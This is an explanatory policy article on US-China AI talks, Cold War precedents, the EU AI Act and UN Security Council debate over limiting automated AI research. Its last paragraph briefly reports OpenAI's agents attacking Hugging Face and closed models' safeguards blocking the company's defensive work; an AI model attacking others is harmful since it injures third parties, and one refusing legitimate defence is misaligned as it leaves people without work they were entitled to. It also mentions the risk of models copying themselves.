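Most analysts expect the two countries to do little together soon. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said how much AI matters for global competition. Kreps said this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts told ABC that modest steps could lead to closer diplomatic ties as more people use the technology. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* were more alarmed and warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

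The more hopeful analysts see the incident channel as practice for something harder. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar point about trade to Ng, saying that the two governments may want to start with something easy, such as agriculture, because early results can build trust. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the September summit, hedged its prediction by adding in its full title that readers shouldn't count them out either.

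Cold War history gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. But the hotline probably didn't cause the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting both agreements, and they had already been negotiating over a nuclear test ban for years. American and Chinese officials don't appear to have begun negotiating over automated research.

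Small agreements could also substitute for large ones. Trump can point to the dialogue, the channel and the accord when asked what he is doing about AI, Xi can point to his words about human control, and both can carry on as before. If the dialogue were a step towards a limit, the two governments would probably start defining automated research or asking technical experts how to verify a limit on it. Another announcement that humans should remain in control would be much weaker evidence of progress.

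Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff truce, which expires in January, will probably take up much of their time.

### Other countries and the United Nations

Other governments have done little about automated research in particular. The European Union has probably done the most. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models should consider the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act does not limit how much of their research AI may do.

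The UN Security Council discussed AI on September 23, 2026, the day before the Washington summit. Roytburg reports that Amodei asked it to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global system of alerts. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. The United States and China can each veto the Security Council's resolutions, so it couldn't impose a limit on either of them.

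In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". For the same reason, many poorer countries would probably be reluctant to enforce a limit on automated AI research if it left the best AI in American hands.

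Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council an example of what such countries fear. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue argued that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. A limit that only the largest companies could afford to comply with would increase that concentration.
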